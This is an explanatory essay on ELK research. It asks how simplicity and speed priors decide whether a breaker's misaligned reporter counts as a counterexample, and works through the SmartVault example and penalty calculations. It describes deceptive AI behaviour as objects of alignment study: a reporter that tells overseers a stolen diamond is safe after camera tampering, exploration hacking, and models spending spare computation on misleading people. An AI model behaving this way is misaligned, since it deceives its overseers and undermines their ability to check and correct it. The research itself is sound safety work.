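# Simplicity and speed priors as criteria for admissible misaligned models

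## The game, the honest model and its rival

Simplicity priors and speed priors rank possible models before any data comes in. A simplicity prior favours models with short descriptions, and a speed prior favours models that need little computation. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, use these priors to judge counterexamples to proposed training methods. One researcher, the builder, proposes a way of training an AI system, and another, the breaker, describes a misaligned model that the training might produce instead of the intended one. This happens on paper, with no experiment to decide who is right, so someone has to judge whether the breaker's model counts. One test is whether training would favour it over the honest model because it is shorter to describe or faster to run. A model is admissible if the judge accepts it as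 a counterexample.

Much of the public record of this game comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that Paul Christiano founded. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) looked for a way to train an AI system to report facts that it has worked out but that its human overseers cannot see. They took nine training strategies and looked for a misaligned model that would defeat each. Nearly every round compares the same two models, one honest and one not, so a ruling on simplicity or speed decides which of the two is simpler or needs less computation.

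### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

The running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that uses sensors and actuators to protect a diamond from thieves. People cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated robbery, so an AI system does it for them. The system's core is the predictor, a trained model that takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate forecast footage, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure picks the action sequence whose forecast the second model rates highest.

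That last step can go wrong. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or makes the camera show a diamond whatever happens in the room, yields excellent footage. A person can't detect such a plan by reading the action sequence, which is too complicated to follow. More cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want the diamond's safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the owner's AI could fool them.

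But the predictor must in some sense contain the missing fact. If the footage will look fine only because of tampering, an accurate forecast depends on the tampering, so something inside the predictor has to reflect it. This is the reason for adding a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The simplest way to train a reporter is to let a weak AI run the vault, so people can follow everything it does and spot any tampering. People answer questions about what happened, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. The builder hopes the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI does things nobody can follow.

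### Two reporters that agree wherever people can check

To say exactly what the reporter might learn instead, the breaker needs a test case, which is a hypothetical world with the relevant details filled in. Here those details are how the predictor and the humans reason, and in the standard test case both use Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, drawn as nodes with arrows between them. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first, and each node has a probability for each of its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Together these determine the probability of every complete state, so someone who observes a few nodes can infer how likely the values of the others are. Generating a random state is easy, since each node can be sampled after the nodes that point to it, but inference can be very hard, because it requires finding the states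 that best explain an observation.

The predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and for the actions, infers the rest, and reads off the second part of the video. The humans see the actions and both parts of the video, and infer the values of their own nodes. Christiano and colleagues held that a sound strategy should also work in this tidy case, though they did not assume a real network would be this tidy.

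The two nets need not share concepts, and such a difference is an ontology mismatch. The predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The humans might have one node for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "in a robber's pack". A reporter can bridge that gap in two ways:

- The direct translator looks through the predictor's points, finds the diamond, and sets the human node to match. It tells people what the predictor has worked out, in their own terms.
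- The human simulator takes only the footage and the action sequence from the predictor. It runs the human's inference on them and reports what a person watching would believe.

Christiano had written the contrast as a pair of formulas in an earlier post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Let q be a question and ω the observations. The human's model consists of possible histories s, a probability distribution P over them, and a function O that gives the observations each history would produce. Primes mark the AI's versions of the same things. Then:

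HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The first formula is the human simulator, which updates the human's beliefs on the footage and answers from the result. The second is the direct translator, which updates the AI's beliefs, translates the result using a map c from the AI's histories to the human's, and answers from that. The simulator needs P and O, while the translator needs c, which may not be simple.

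The honest model and its rival can pass the same training and then give different answers. Suppose the training set has three episodes and one question, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A fourth episode comes after training.

| Episode | What happens | What the footage shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | Nobody comes | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
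| 2 (training) | A thief walks out with the diamond | Theft, then a bare pedestal | No | No | No |
| 3 (training) | A thief props a photograph before the lens and takes the diamond; the photograph slips | Diamond, then a bare pedestal | No | No | No |
| 4 (after training) | The AI corrupts the camera's memory and a thief takes the diamond | Diamond on pedestal | none | No | Yes |

Both reporters get all three training episodes right. The fourth episode has the same footage as the first. The actions differ, but to a person they look like routine memory accesses, so the simulated person draws the same conclusion as in the first. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a similar pair of worlds, with identical footage but a diamond in only one.

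A model can be a human simulator without malice or a plan. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski treated the human simulator as an example of a common kind of counterexample, in which feedback that fits the behaviour people want to teach also fits a precise model of the feedback process.

### Why better training data did not separate them

An obvious repair is to find training questions on which the two reporters differ, for example by having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a human could think of. The operator builds a plan around flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing amiss. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the answer wrong. But the breaker can reply with a better simulator, which makes the best inferences it can within the human's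 Bayes net and so checks all hundred flaws. This simulator fails only on tampering that uses ideas missing from that net, such as a fact about transistors that no human knows, and the operator cannot deliberately produce examples of such tampering.

The builder can then use AI assistants to teach people the missing ideas. Christiano and colleagues granted, for the sake of argument, that such assistants would be honest, but objected that this strategy might need too much computation. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks, may find knowledge with much less computation than any process that also has to explain it, just as it may be easier to predict how a protein folds than to explain why. A strategy that needs far more computation than training the original predictor does not meet their requirements.

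In a final attempt, an optimiser finds the Bayes net that predicts best, and people adopt it. But that net may contain no node for "diamond", in which case people can use it to label only the footage itself.

A similar objection applies to adding sensors that the predictor never trains on. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* argues that the human simulator can predict those readings too and report what a person would infer from the full set.

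The rival therefore improves whenever the data does. Christiano and colleagues kept calling it the human simulator even when it makes the best inferences available in the best model that people could come to understand. When the Alignment Research Center later invited outsiders to submit strategies, its *Prizes for ELK proposals* said that better data would probably not be enough and that the training loss should also include a term that depends on the model's structure.

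### How a penalty breaks the tie

Training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly its answers fit the labels. When two reporters have the same loss, inductive bias determines which one training produces. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning procedure favor one model over another that fits the data equally well, and all learning depends on it. For example, a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", fits any amount of data from 2021. Christiano and colleagues left such reporters out of the game because they expected ordinary training methods to eliminate them.

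A builder can add a bias on purpose. A penalty, or regularizer, charges the model for some property besides its answers, and training then minimises

loss + λ × penalty

where λ is a positive number that sets how heavily the penalty counts. If the direct translator and the human simulator have equal loss, the loss cancels when one subtracts one total from the other. What remains is λ times the difference in their penalties. The reporter with the lower penalty wins, and among exact ties the size of λ makes no difference to the result.

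The two most important penalties here are on description length and running time. Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a model, roughly the length of the shortest file from which someone could rebuild it. Running time is the number of computation steps the model uses to answer a question. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a short program may run for a year, while a huge lookup table may answer immediately. Measuring either one for a neural network requires further choices.

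A prior assigns each possible model a weight before any data is seen, and the data then rules some models out. If a simplicity prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit of description, it ranks models that fit the data equally well exactly as a penalty on description length would.

Suppose the loss is the share of training answers that disagree with the labels, and λ is 0.1, as in Christiano and colleagues' sample code. If the direct translator has a penalty of 2, the human simulator has a penalty of 3, and neither makes errors, their totals are 0.2 and 0.3, so training should select the translator. If the penalties were reversed, training should select the simulator on the same data. In the three-episode training set above, a reporter that always answers "No" gets one episode wrong, so its total is about 0.33 even if its penalty is close to zero. That is higher than the other two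 totals, but a large enough λ would make it the lowest, so a builder cannot simply raise λ.

### Labelling errors

The tie holds only if the labels are right. When a person mislabels an episode, the human simulator copies the mistake and the direct translator does not, so the simulator has the lower loss. Christiano had already raised the problem in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, where the honest reporter is called the "intended policy" and its rival, which games the loss, the "instrumental policy". In a comment on another post, *A problem and three ideas*, the requirement is that the two losses be exactly equal. Eliezer Yudkowsky traced the difficulty to where labels come from. In the example in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, a strawberry reaches a pedestal, and a person sees it, classifies it and presses a button. The button press is the label,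 so anything that predicts labels perfectly has to model the person as well as the strawberry.

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless set labelling errors aside. They thought several remedies were promising, such as marking an answer wrong only when another is unambiguously better, or training an AI critic to point out how a confident human might be mistaken. Flawless labels would also not break the tie, so the builder needs a favourable inductive bias anyway, and that bias lets the translator win despite some labelling errors. In the numerical example, the translator leads by 0.1. If one label in a hundred is wrong, its total rises from 0.2 to 0.21, still below the simulator's 0.3. The simulator overtakes it only if more than one label in ten is wrong, whereas a single wrong label would be enough if the translator had no lead.

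The person judging a round assumes that the labels are correct, so a breaker has not yet answered the builder if the bad reporter wins only by copying human mistakes.

### The steps of a round

Christiano had described much the same method in *My research methodology*. In the 2021 version a round has five steps, given here with the moves from the simplest training strategy:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy: train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
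2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail: the predictor and the humans reason with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should find in that test case: the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could find instead: the human simulator.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. This can mean asking for more details and finding an inconsistency in them, or arguing that training would find the desired reporter after all.

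If the builder succeeds, play returns to step 2 and the breaker looks for a new counterexample. If the breaker succeeds, play returns to step 1 and the builder needs a new strategy, though in practice the builder can often revise the desired reporter first, sometimes using ideas from the bad one. Both sides stay informal for as long as they can, like mathematicians skipping the routine parts of a proof, on the understanding that either could fill in the details if asked.

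Demski preferred to see the game as cooperative. Both players want a plan that works, and one is responsible for avoiding the acceptance of a bad plan, the other for avoiding the rejection of a good one.

Simplicity and speed matter at step 5. Once the losses tie, claiming that training would find the direct translator "after all" amounts to claiming that the translator has the lower penalty. The breaker responds with a test case in which the translator's penalty is higher. The five steps include no referee. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they could usually tell who was going to win well before either side was fully precise. They had no formal definition of when a model really knows that its answer is wrong, and left the final decision to human judgment.

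## What the breaker has to show

A breaker has to convince the judge that the proposed model would do something clearly bad and that training could produce it. Simplicity and speed bear only on the second point. Even a thoroughly dishonest model fails as a counterexample if the judge isn't convinced that training could produce it.

### A wrong answer from a model that knows better

Christiano and colleagues set three conditions for a bad answer:

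- The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- Its answer is unambiguously wrong. The question usually concerns something concrete, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and the case is a clear one. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has plainly stolen it. If someone replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years, people could disagree about whether a theft took place.
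- The model knows that its answer is wrong. This is most likely when it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event and also denies that the event happened.

People only have to understand what it means for the diamond to be gone, not how the thief took it.

Knowledge is the hardest of these to check. Christiano and colleagues gave informal tests for it instead of a definition. Something in the model's computation should vary reliably with the fact, and the model should get a lower loss because of it. For example, a forecast that shows a diamond because of tampering would score badly if the camera still worked properly. They treated a counterexample that clearly passes all the tests as compelling, but did not claim that every case of knowledge must pass them.

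The human simulator easily meets the three conditions, because it gives wrong answers no matter how simple the question is or how much the predictor understands. Christiano and colleagues mostly kept to clear cases like this one. They would count it as a very promising step if builders found a strategy whose only remaining failures were debatable.

### A failure story stands until someone refutes it

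In *My research methodology*, Christiano looked for training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with an AI strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked in the comments how Christiano decides that a story is good enough to make him look for a new method. Christiano answered that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible", and called this a pretty low bar. So once the breaker has told a coherent story, the builder has to show that it is implausible.

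The 2021 game has the same bar. Christiano and colleagues defended the Bayes-net test case by arguing that it is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. If the predictor happens to reason that way, the strategy has to work, "regardless of how likely that is". They thought a messy, realistic predictor would probably do something like Bayes-net inference among other things. They doubted that the messiness would save a builder's strategy, though the strategy might not fail until the predictor was larger. As a caricature, they imagined that a method that works on tidy predictors of up to 10⁹ parameters might work on messy ones of up to 10¹², because most of a messy predictor's parameters do not belong to one unified model.

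A builder can reply in several ways. If the test case leaves out an important property of real learning, the builder can name the property and demand a test case that includes it. The builder can dismiss a story that depends on a weak model, such as one that cannot use natural language or roughly grasp what people want. The builder can also make a general argument. For example, if the breaker claims that gradient descent finds some knowledge far more efficiently than science does, the builder might try to prove that groups of people can learn anything that gradient descent can. Christiano and colleagues did not see how that proof would go, or how to catch a contradiction in a breaker who says "no" whenever the builder asks whether people could learn the fact in a particular way. This is a weakness in the rule, because a story made up of denials is easy to tell and very hard to refute.

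Christiano did strike out one of his own stories as inconsistent. It concerned imitative generalisation, the idea that people adopt whichever model of the world predicts best among the models they can understand. Roughly, the search for that model maximises

log P(m) + log P(video | m)

where P(m) is how probable the model m seems to people beforehand and P(video | m) is how well it predicts the footage. In the story, the AI's best model simulates the world atom by atom, and the footage can be read straight off the simulated atoms. Now add a statement about how the atoms relate to diamonds. The footage was already predictable, so the second term stays the same, while the first term falls because the model now makes one more claim. The search therefore leaves the statement out, and people end up with a model that predicts every pixel and contains nothing about diamonds.

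The flaw is that the computer running the simulation is sometimes part of the scene, so it would have to simulate itself in full detail along with everything else, which is impossible. Christiano felt "a temporary sigh of relief" and then repaired the story. The AI has to model some parts of the world only approximately, but its model could still work at a lower level than human concepts, or it could be simpler than the human model and alien to it. Statements about diamonds would again lower the first term without raising the second.

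The perfect simulation was impossible, but the breaker's story worked against the proposal because statements about diamonds do not improve the forecast. A judge who finds a contradiction should therefore ask whether the story still works without the contradictory detail, and give the breaker a chance to remove it.

Some stories are consistent with the known facts but violate an assumption that people would like to rely on. Christiano wanted that assumption stated, and would then exclude the stories that violate it. One commenter asked whether a builder could use this step to assume that a certain kind of misprediction is possible but very improbable. That would not be enough in the 2021 game, because a builder cannot dismiss a story there just because it is improbable.

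### Inductive bias as a filter and as a penalty

Inductive bias enters the rulings in two ways. One is as a filter, an assumption about ordinary training that both players accept before the round starts. Christiano and colleagues used such a filter to exclude the reporter that says "banana" in 2022. They reasoned that a reporter can generalise only if training includes some regularisation, such as early stopping, or if gradient descent tends to find certain kinds of model anyway.

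The builder can also use inductive bias, by adding a penalty to the loss. The builder has to announce the penalty first, so the breaker can look for a world in which the penalty favours the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues countered a penalty on description length by imagining a predictor so large that translating its concepts takes more bits than writing down the human's whole model.

This can look like a double standard. Christiano and colleagues wanted a strategy that works however training shapes the model, yet they trusted training to eliminate the banana reporter and did not trust it to eliminate the human simulator. Writing out the costs helps to decide whether that is fair. The numbers below are invented:

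| Reporter | Description length with a small predictor | Description length with a large predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 5,000 bits | 50,000 bits |
| Banana reporter | 5,040 bits | 50,040 bits |
| Human simulator | 20,000 bits | 20,000 bits |

The banana reporter is the direct translator with an exception added. Whatever world the breaker picks, the banana reporter takes 40 more bits to describe than the translator and runs slightly longer because it has to check the date. The human simulator takes more bits to describe than the translator when the predictor is small and fewer when the predictor is large, so a breaker who picks the large predictor can argue that a simplicity prior favors the simulator.

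The two rulings are therefore consistent if the judge bars a candidate whenever an honest reporter fits the data equally well and has a lower penalty in every test case. Christiano and colleagues did not state this rule, and which candidates it bars depends on how the penalty is defined. Someone could invent a programming language in which saying "banana" in 2022 is the default and answering properly takes extra code. A reporter that stops computing as soon as it can tell what people will believe may also have a longer description than the translator but run faster, in which case the rule would not bar it if the penalty is on running time.

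The rule also makes the empirical assumption that real training favours simpler and faster models. The worst-case standard needs some assumption of this kind, because infinitely many absurd reporters fit any finite training set, and if they were all admissible, no strategy could meet the standard.

The builder can make a similar comparison during a round. Christiano told Shah that, faced with a failure story, he would first try to describe the kind of model that training had produced. He might then challenge the story by finding another model that does better on the training set or that training would find more easily. This rules out the breaker's candidate, but it saves the strategy only if the model that training produces instead is honest.

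### How unlikely is too unlikely

A commenter on *My research methodology* put Christiano's goal in logical form. In symbols, it is

∃ s ∀ w ∈ W: s is safe in w

where s is a training strategy and W is the set of plausible worlds. To look for such a strategy, researchers pick a candidate s and search W for a world where it fails. They add that world to a list, find a strategy that is safe in every world on the list, and search W again. They stop when the search for a failure comes up empty. A judge who admits a counterexample is deciding that its world belongs in W. If W is too large, no strategy will pass, and if it is too small, a dangerous one might.

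Another commenter described five standards that a researcher could apply:

1. Naive: there is a story about how the scheme works.
2. Typical case: after a hard search for failures, failure does not seem the most likely outcome.
3. Worst case: after a hard search, nobody can think of a plausible failure.
4. Ordinary paranoia: nobody can think of a failure that is logically and physically possible.
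5. Security mindset: in addition, someone can write out an argument that the scheme will not fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

The commenter thought Christiano was using the worst-case standard but asked what "plausible" meant. A loose reading would turn that standard into ordinary paranoia, and a strict one would bring it close to the typical case. Christiano saw little difference between the worst case and ordinary paranoia, and no need for a firm line between them. He aimed to keep going until even the most plausible remaining failure was obviously implausible. He saw security mindset as a more distant stopping point and expected experiments to replace more of the theory on the way there.

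That answer suits a researcher deciding what to work on next. It helps a judge less, because the disputed candidates are often possible but improbable.

Another difficulty, raised by Shah, is that one story seems to defeat every scheme. The designers overlook some circumstance, training produces a heuristic that works in every circumstance they considered but fails in the one they missed, and then that circumstance arises. Nothing known about the world contradicts this. Christiano agreed that this was basically where he starts, but he wanted the breaker to specify the heuristic and the circumstance and explain why together they lead to disaster. He would ask for more detail only a limited number of times, since nobody can fill in a billion parameters one at a time, and he granted that this takes discretion. Shah didn't think they disagreed, but he doubted that he could apply the method himself.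 Other judges may have the same trouble, so it helps if they ask for the same details in every round.

Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* keeps the game but allows the builder to argue that a plan will probably work. A builder who thinks a counterexample is improbable must state the assumptions that make it so. The breaker can attack an assumption with a plausible case in which it is false, or find a case that fits every assumption and still ends badly, which exposes a gap in the argument. The judge also has to consider similar cases that the breaker has not spelled out, because a counterexample that is very improbable on its own may belong to a large family of cases whose combined probability is too high to ignore.

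In the comments, Demski gave an example in which a builder's argument needs at least one of several coins to land heads, and the breaker objects that they might all land tails. With ten fair coins the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be far too high if the result would be a catastrophe. With billions of coins the objection is probably not worth worrying about, though under the worst-case standard the breaker would win in both cases.

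The commenter TurnTrout objected that the game pushes people to assume one speculative danger after another until they end up "somewhere really weird". TurnTrout's example is a network trained by prediction and imitation, then rewarded for approaching a diamond. TurnTrout conjectured that such a network would not yet model its own training in detail when the rewards began. The first rewards could then strengthen its concept of a diamond, and circuits that model the training process might never develop. Whether that is right depends on inductive bias and the details of training. In TurnTrout's experience, though, people hear that the AI might model the feedback process and conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning won't work, when they could instead ask which settings would make the breaker's claim true or false.

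Demski replied that the builder is free to make this argument and test it. He admitted to a bias against such tests because he did not see how to apply results from today's systems to much more capable ones with high confidence. TurnTrout accepted that the complaint was more about how people tend to play the game than about the game itself.

They still disagreed about simplicity. Demski expected a large enough network to contain the unwanted circuits from the start, so training would have to select against them. He thought a simplicity measure that reliably ruled out models of the training process would basically solve the problem of models that hide bad goals until later. But he doubted that preferring short programs would rule them out, because the shortest program that fits a lot of data from our universe may well model the universe, including the training process. TurnTrout claimed only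 that simpler features would form first and steer what the network learned afterwards, even if it might eventually model its training.

TurnTrout's objection is strongest when people treat an admitted counterexample as a forecast. Demski also warns that breakers' statements are easy to mistake for confident predictions. Under the worst-case standard, admitting the human simulator means only that the builder has not ruled it out in every plausible world. The builder's strategy may still be worth trying.

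### Putting the assumption in writing

Builders can make the judge's work easier by writing down what they assume about training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) does this for a method in which two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards it. A safety case is a developer's reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a given setting. The sketch numbers each claim, gives the evidence for it, and lists its "defeaters", meaning possible facts that would undermine the claim.

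Their argument requires training to reach an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better with a different policy. They argue that the system would be mostly honest there, but training might settle somewhere else. They claim that the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain highly rewarded strategies so that training does not reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this claim "mostly a hunch" and leave its evidence box blank. They also list two rival explanations of how training could miss the equilibrium:

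- Gradient descent might get stuck in a local minimum. They have no good evidence against this.
- The model might manipulate its own training by using knowledge of how its loss changes with its parameters. They set this aside because the system in their scenario is not extremely superhuman.

They do not yet know how to rule out exploration hacking either, and conclude that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

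Like the exclusion of the banana reporter, this is a guess about which of the possible models training will find. Christiano and colleagues put their guess in a footnote, while Buhl and colleagues gave theirs a number and an empty box, so a breaker can see where to attack.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) contains an assumption even closer to the contest between translator and simulator. Its safety theorem groups predictors by their loss and requires bad predictors to be a small fraction of each group, at least for the harmful events that matter in practice. The paper gives a structural argument for this assumption but does not prove it for specific scenarios. A builder in Demski's version of the game could state the assumption explicitly. In the worst-case version, a breaker would only need to describe a plausible world in which the bad fraction is large.

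### AI systems as breakers

AI systems already do work that resembles the breaker's. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) trains language models to find counterexamples in mathematics. One model proposes a counterexample, and another writes a formal proof that it works. The trained system substantially outperforms the baselines. One example problem in the paper is a theorem with the condition x(13) ≠ 420 deleted, and a function with x(13) = 420 is a counterexample to the resulting statement.

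A counterexample to an alignment scheme rarely comes with a proof, so someone has to judge the argument. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests a related skill. It takes experiment proposals from published machine-learning papers, adds a flaw that invalidates each experiment, and has models compare the original and altered versions. Even frontier reasoning models make mistakes. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 plays an expert who critiques and scores a 1,000-word plan for an alignment experiment. A score cannot show whether an objection is correct, so an AI breaker should give the judge something to check line by line.

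### What to submit

A submission should begin by naming the claim it attacks. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers do this conveniently by labelling every defeater with the number of the claim it challenges. For example, D1.1-1, the first objection to claim C1.1, is that a model with stealth but no awareness of its situation could still cause severe harm, because its context window might supply the relevant information.

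After that, the breaker should write out both models and give the cost of each. Here is a short submission against a penalty on description length, using the invented numbers from above:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim under attack | With this penalty, training finds the direct translator. |
| Test case | A large predictor tracks what is at every point in space. People think in terms of objects. All labels are correct. |
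| Honest model | Find the points that contain the diamond, set the human's "where is the diamond" node to match, and answer from that node. |
| Bad model | Take the footage and actions, run the human's inference on them, and answer with the result. |
| Answers in training | Both models match every label. |
| Failure | The AI corrupts the camera's memory and a thief takes the diamond. The honest model answers "No" and the bad model answers "Yes". |
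| Why the bad model knows better | The predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond only because it has tracked the tampering. |
| Costs | Honest model: 50,000 bits. Bad model: 20,000 bits. |

The breaker has to show that the prior penalizes the bad model less than the good one, so the bad model's penalty alone proves nothing. The breaker must calculate both penalties with the same measure and for the same test case. A breaker who takes the translator's penalty from a world with a huge predictor and the simulator's from a world with simpler humans has not shown that the simulator's penalty is smaller in any single world.

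The breaker should also itemize what contributes to each reporter's complexity and computation time. Christiano and colleagues counted three parts for the human simulator: the human's model of the world, the inference method, and a way to extract the observations from the predictor. If the breaker omits one, the simulator looks simpler or faster than it is. Anything both reporters need, such as code for reading the question, cancels out.

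Exact figures are rarely available, and Christiano and colleagues did not require them. But if nobody could make a vague counterexample more precise, they took that as a sign of relying too much on intuition. A breaker without figures can still show which model is more complex or needs more computation, identify the part responsible for the difference, and explain how the gap changes as the predictor grows.

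## Choosing how to measure a model's cost

The sample submission measures models only in bits because its target is a penalty on description length. Once running time matters too, the judge needs a rule for weighing bits against steps. Several rules exist, and they can rank the same two models differently.

### Priors over programs

The best-known simplicity prior comes from Ray Solomonoff, who began the theory of prediction by short programs in the 1960s. A program p that is ℓ(p) bits long gets the weight 2^−ℓ(p), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin once for each bit. As Schmidhuber (2003) explains in *The New AI*, the prior probability of some data x is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x:

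M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

Running time does not appear in the formula, so two programs of the same length have the same weight even if one takes a second and the other takes a century. No algorithm can compute M exactly.

The programs run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other. Switching to a different universal machine changes a program's length by at most the length of the program that makes one machine imitate the other. The switch could therefore reverse the 40-bit gap between the direct translator and the banana reporter, but it could reverse a 30,000-bit gap only if the imitation programs were very long.

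Leonid Levin's measure adds the logarithm of the running time t. In bits, the definition in Levin's *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984) is

Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x) }

where the minimum is over programs that produce x. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit. The logarithm comes from the theory of search. Suppose a search runs all programs side by side and halves a program's share of the time for each bit of its length. A 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time, so if it needs 1,000 steps, the search gets its answer after about a million. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, which is the program's 10 bits plus the logarithm of its 1,000 steps. Levin showed that trying candidates in order of this cost solves any search problem as fast as any algorithm can, up to a constant factor.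 Gradient descent does not search this way, so a builder who wants to use the logarithm for neural networks needs another reason.

Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the name "speed prior" in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. He started from the postulate that the total probability of everything that takes longer than t to compute should be inversely proportional to t. To get such a prior, he ran all programs in phases. In phase i, every program of at most i bits runs for 2^(i−ℓ(p)) instructions. The speed prior is then

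S(x) = Σᵢ 2^−i Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

where the inner sum covers the programs that produce x in phase i. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that this equals, up to a constant factor,

S(x) ≈ Σ 2^−2ℓ(p) / t(p, x)

Length counts twice because a longer program finishes in a later phase and also has a lower weight within each phase. One extra bit therefore lowers a program's prior weight as much as quadrupling its running time. Filan and colleagues proposed a variant with 2^−ℓ(p) in place of 2^−2ℓ(p), which restores Levin's rate of one bit per doubling of running time. Neither prior can be computed in polynomial time, so a builder would have to use something cruder in a training loss.

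### How the exchange rate picks the winner

For the large predictor in the sample submission, the direct translator needs 50,000 bits and the human simulator needs 20,000. Their running times, also invented, are 10,000 steps for the translator, which only looks things up in the predictor, and 1,000,000 steps for the simulator, which has to run the human's inference. A simple penalty adds c bits for every step, so the total cost is ℓ + ct.

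| Measure | Human simulator | Direct translator | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length: ℓ | 20,000 | 50,000 | Simulator |
| Levin's cost: ℓ + log₂ t | 20,020 | 50,013 | Simulator |
| Schmidhuber's prior as a cost: 2ℓ + log₂ t | 40,020 | 100,013 | Simulator |
| 100 steps to a bit: ℓ + 0.01t | 30,000 | 50,100 | Simulator |
| 10 steps to a bit: ℓ + 0.1t | 120,000 | 51,000 | Translator |
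| Running time: t | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | Translator |

With the simple penalty, the order reverses when 20,000 + 1,000,000c = 50,000 + 10,000c. This gives c ≈ 0.03, or about one bit per 33 steps.

Speed hardly matters here under the two logarithmic measures. The translator is a hundred times faster, which saves it less than 7 bits. To make up for 30,000 extra bits under Levin's cost, it would have to be 2^30,000 times faster. The theorems that justify the name "speed prior" are about ever longer data, for which the slower programs eventually stop mattering. For instance, if the simulator's running time doubled with every object in the room, about 30,000 objects would make it lose to the translator. But for models with thousands of bits, a builder who asks for a "speed prior" and means Schmidhuber's formula is asking for something close to a simplicity prior.

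A judge who chooses the rate c after seeing the two candidates is also choosing the winner, unless one model is both shorter and faster than the other. Here, any rate below 0.03 makes the simulator admissible, and the builder wins the round at any rate above that.

So the builder has to state c along with the rest of the strategy, before the breaker chooses a test case. Suppose the builder states c = 0.1. The breaker can then describe a stranger predictor, for which the translator needs 500,000 bits and still takes 10,000 steps. The translator's total is now 501,000 and the simulator's is 120,000, so the breaker wins. If the builder could raise c to 0.5 after seeing this case, the totals would be 505,000 and 520,000, and the builder would win again. But the worst-case standard requires one rate that works in every plausible world, and changing c after each test case would show only that each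 world has some rate that works there.

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger notes that many arguments for penalising computation show that some speed prior would favour the honest model. He calls this "hardly comforting" if nobody knows how to find that prior.

### Maximum and average running time

A model takes longer on some questions than on others, so "running time" can mean the average over a set of questions or the maximum. Suppose one reporter always takes 100 steps. Another takes 10 steps on 99 per cent of questions and 1,000 on the rest. The second reporter is faster on average, at about 20 steps, but its maximum of 1,000 steps is higher than the first's.

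The average also depends on the training questions. If the share of hard questions rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, the second reporter's average rises to 109 steps, and that reporter loses on both measures. A builder who penalises average time has to specify the training questions, and a breaker should use the same questions to calculate the penalty.

Paul Colognese prefers the average for another reason, which *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* summarises. Under a maximum, a model can do extra computation on easy inputs without penalty. If the hardest question needs 1,000 steps and an easy one needs only 40, the model can spend another 900 steps on the easy one working out how to mislead people. This raises its average but not its maximum. Colognese adds that memory weakens both kinds of speed penalty, since a model that can store results between episodes may spread its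 scheming over many of them.

Step counts also depend on the type of machine. The same post considers a Turing machine that checks whether a string is some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. A machine with one tape can cross off every other 0 and every other 1 on each pass, checking each time that the remaining counts are both odd or both even. This takes on the order of n log n steps for a string of length n. A machine with two tapes can copy the 0s to the second tape and match them against the 1s in a single sweep, which takes about n steps. For a million symbols, the step counts differ by a factor of about 20, enough to change whether a borderline model is ruled admissible.

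### Circuit size and circuit depth

A Boolean circuit is a fixed network of logic gates with no loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of connections on the longest path from an input to an output. Depth is the time the circuit needs if all gates can work in parallel, while size is the total work.

*A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (2023) defines a prior based on circuit size, which assumes that a mixture of circuits generates the function to be learned. The paper lists two advantages over using programs: circuit size doesn't require choosing a universal machine, and a circuit always finishes in time proportional to its number of gates, while a short program may run for a very long time.

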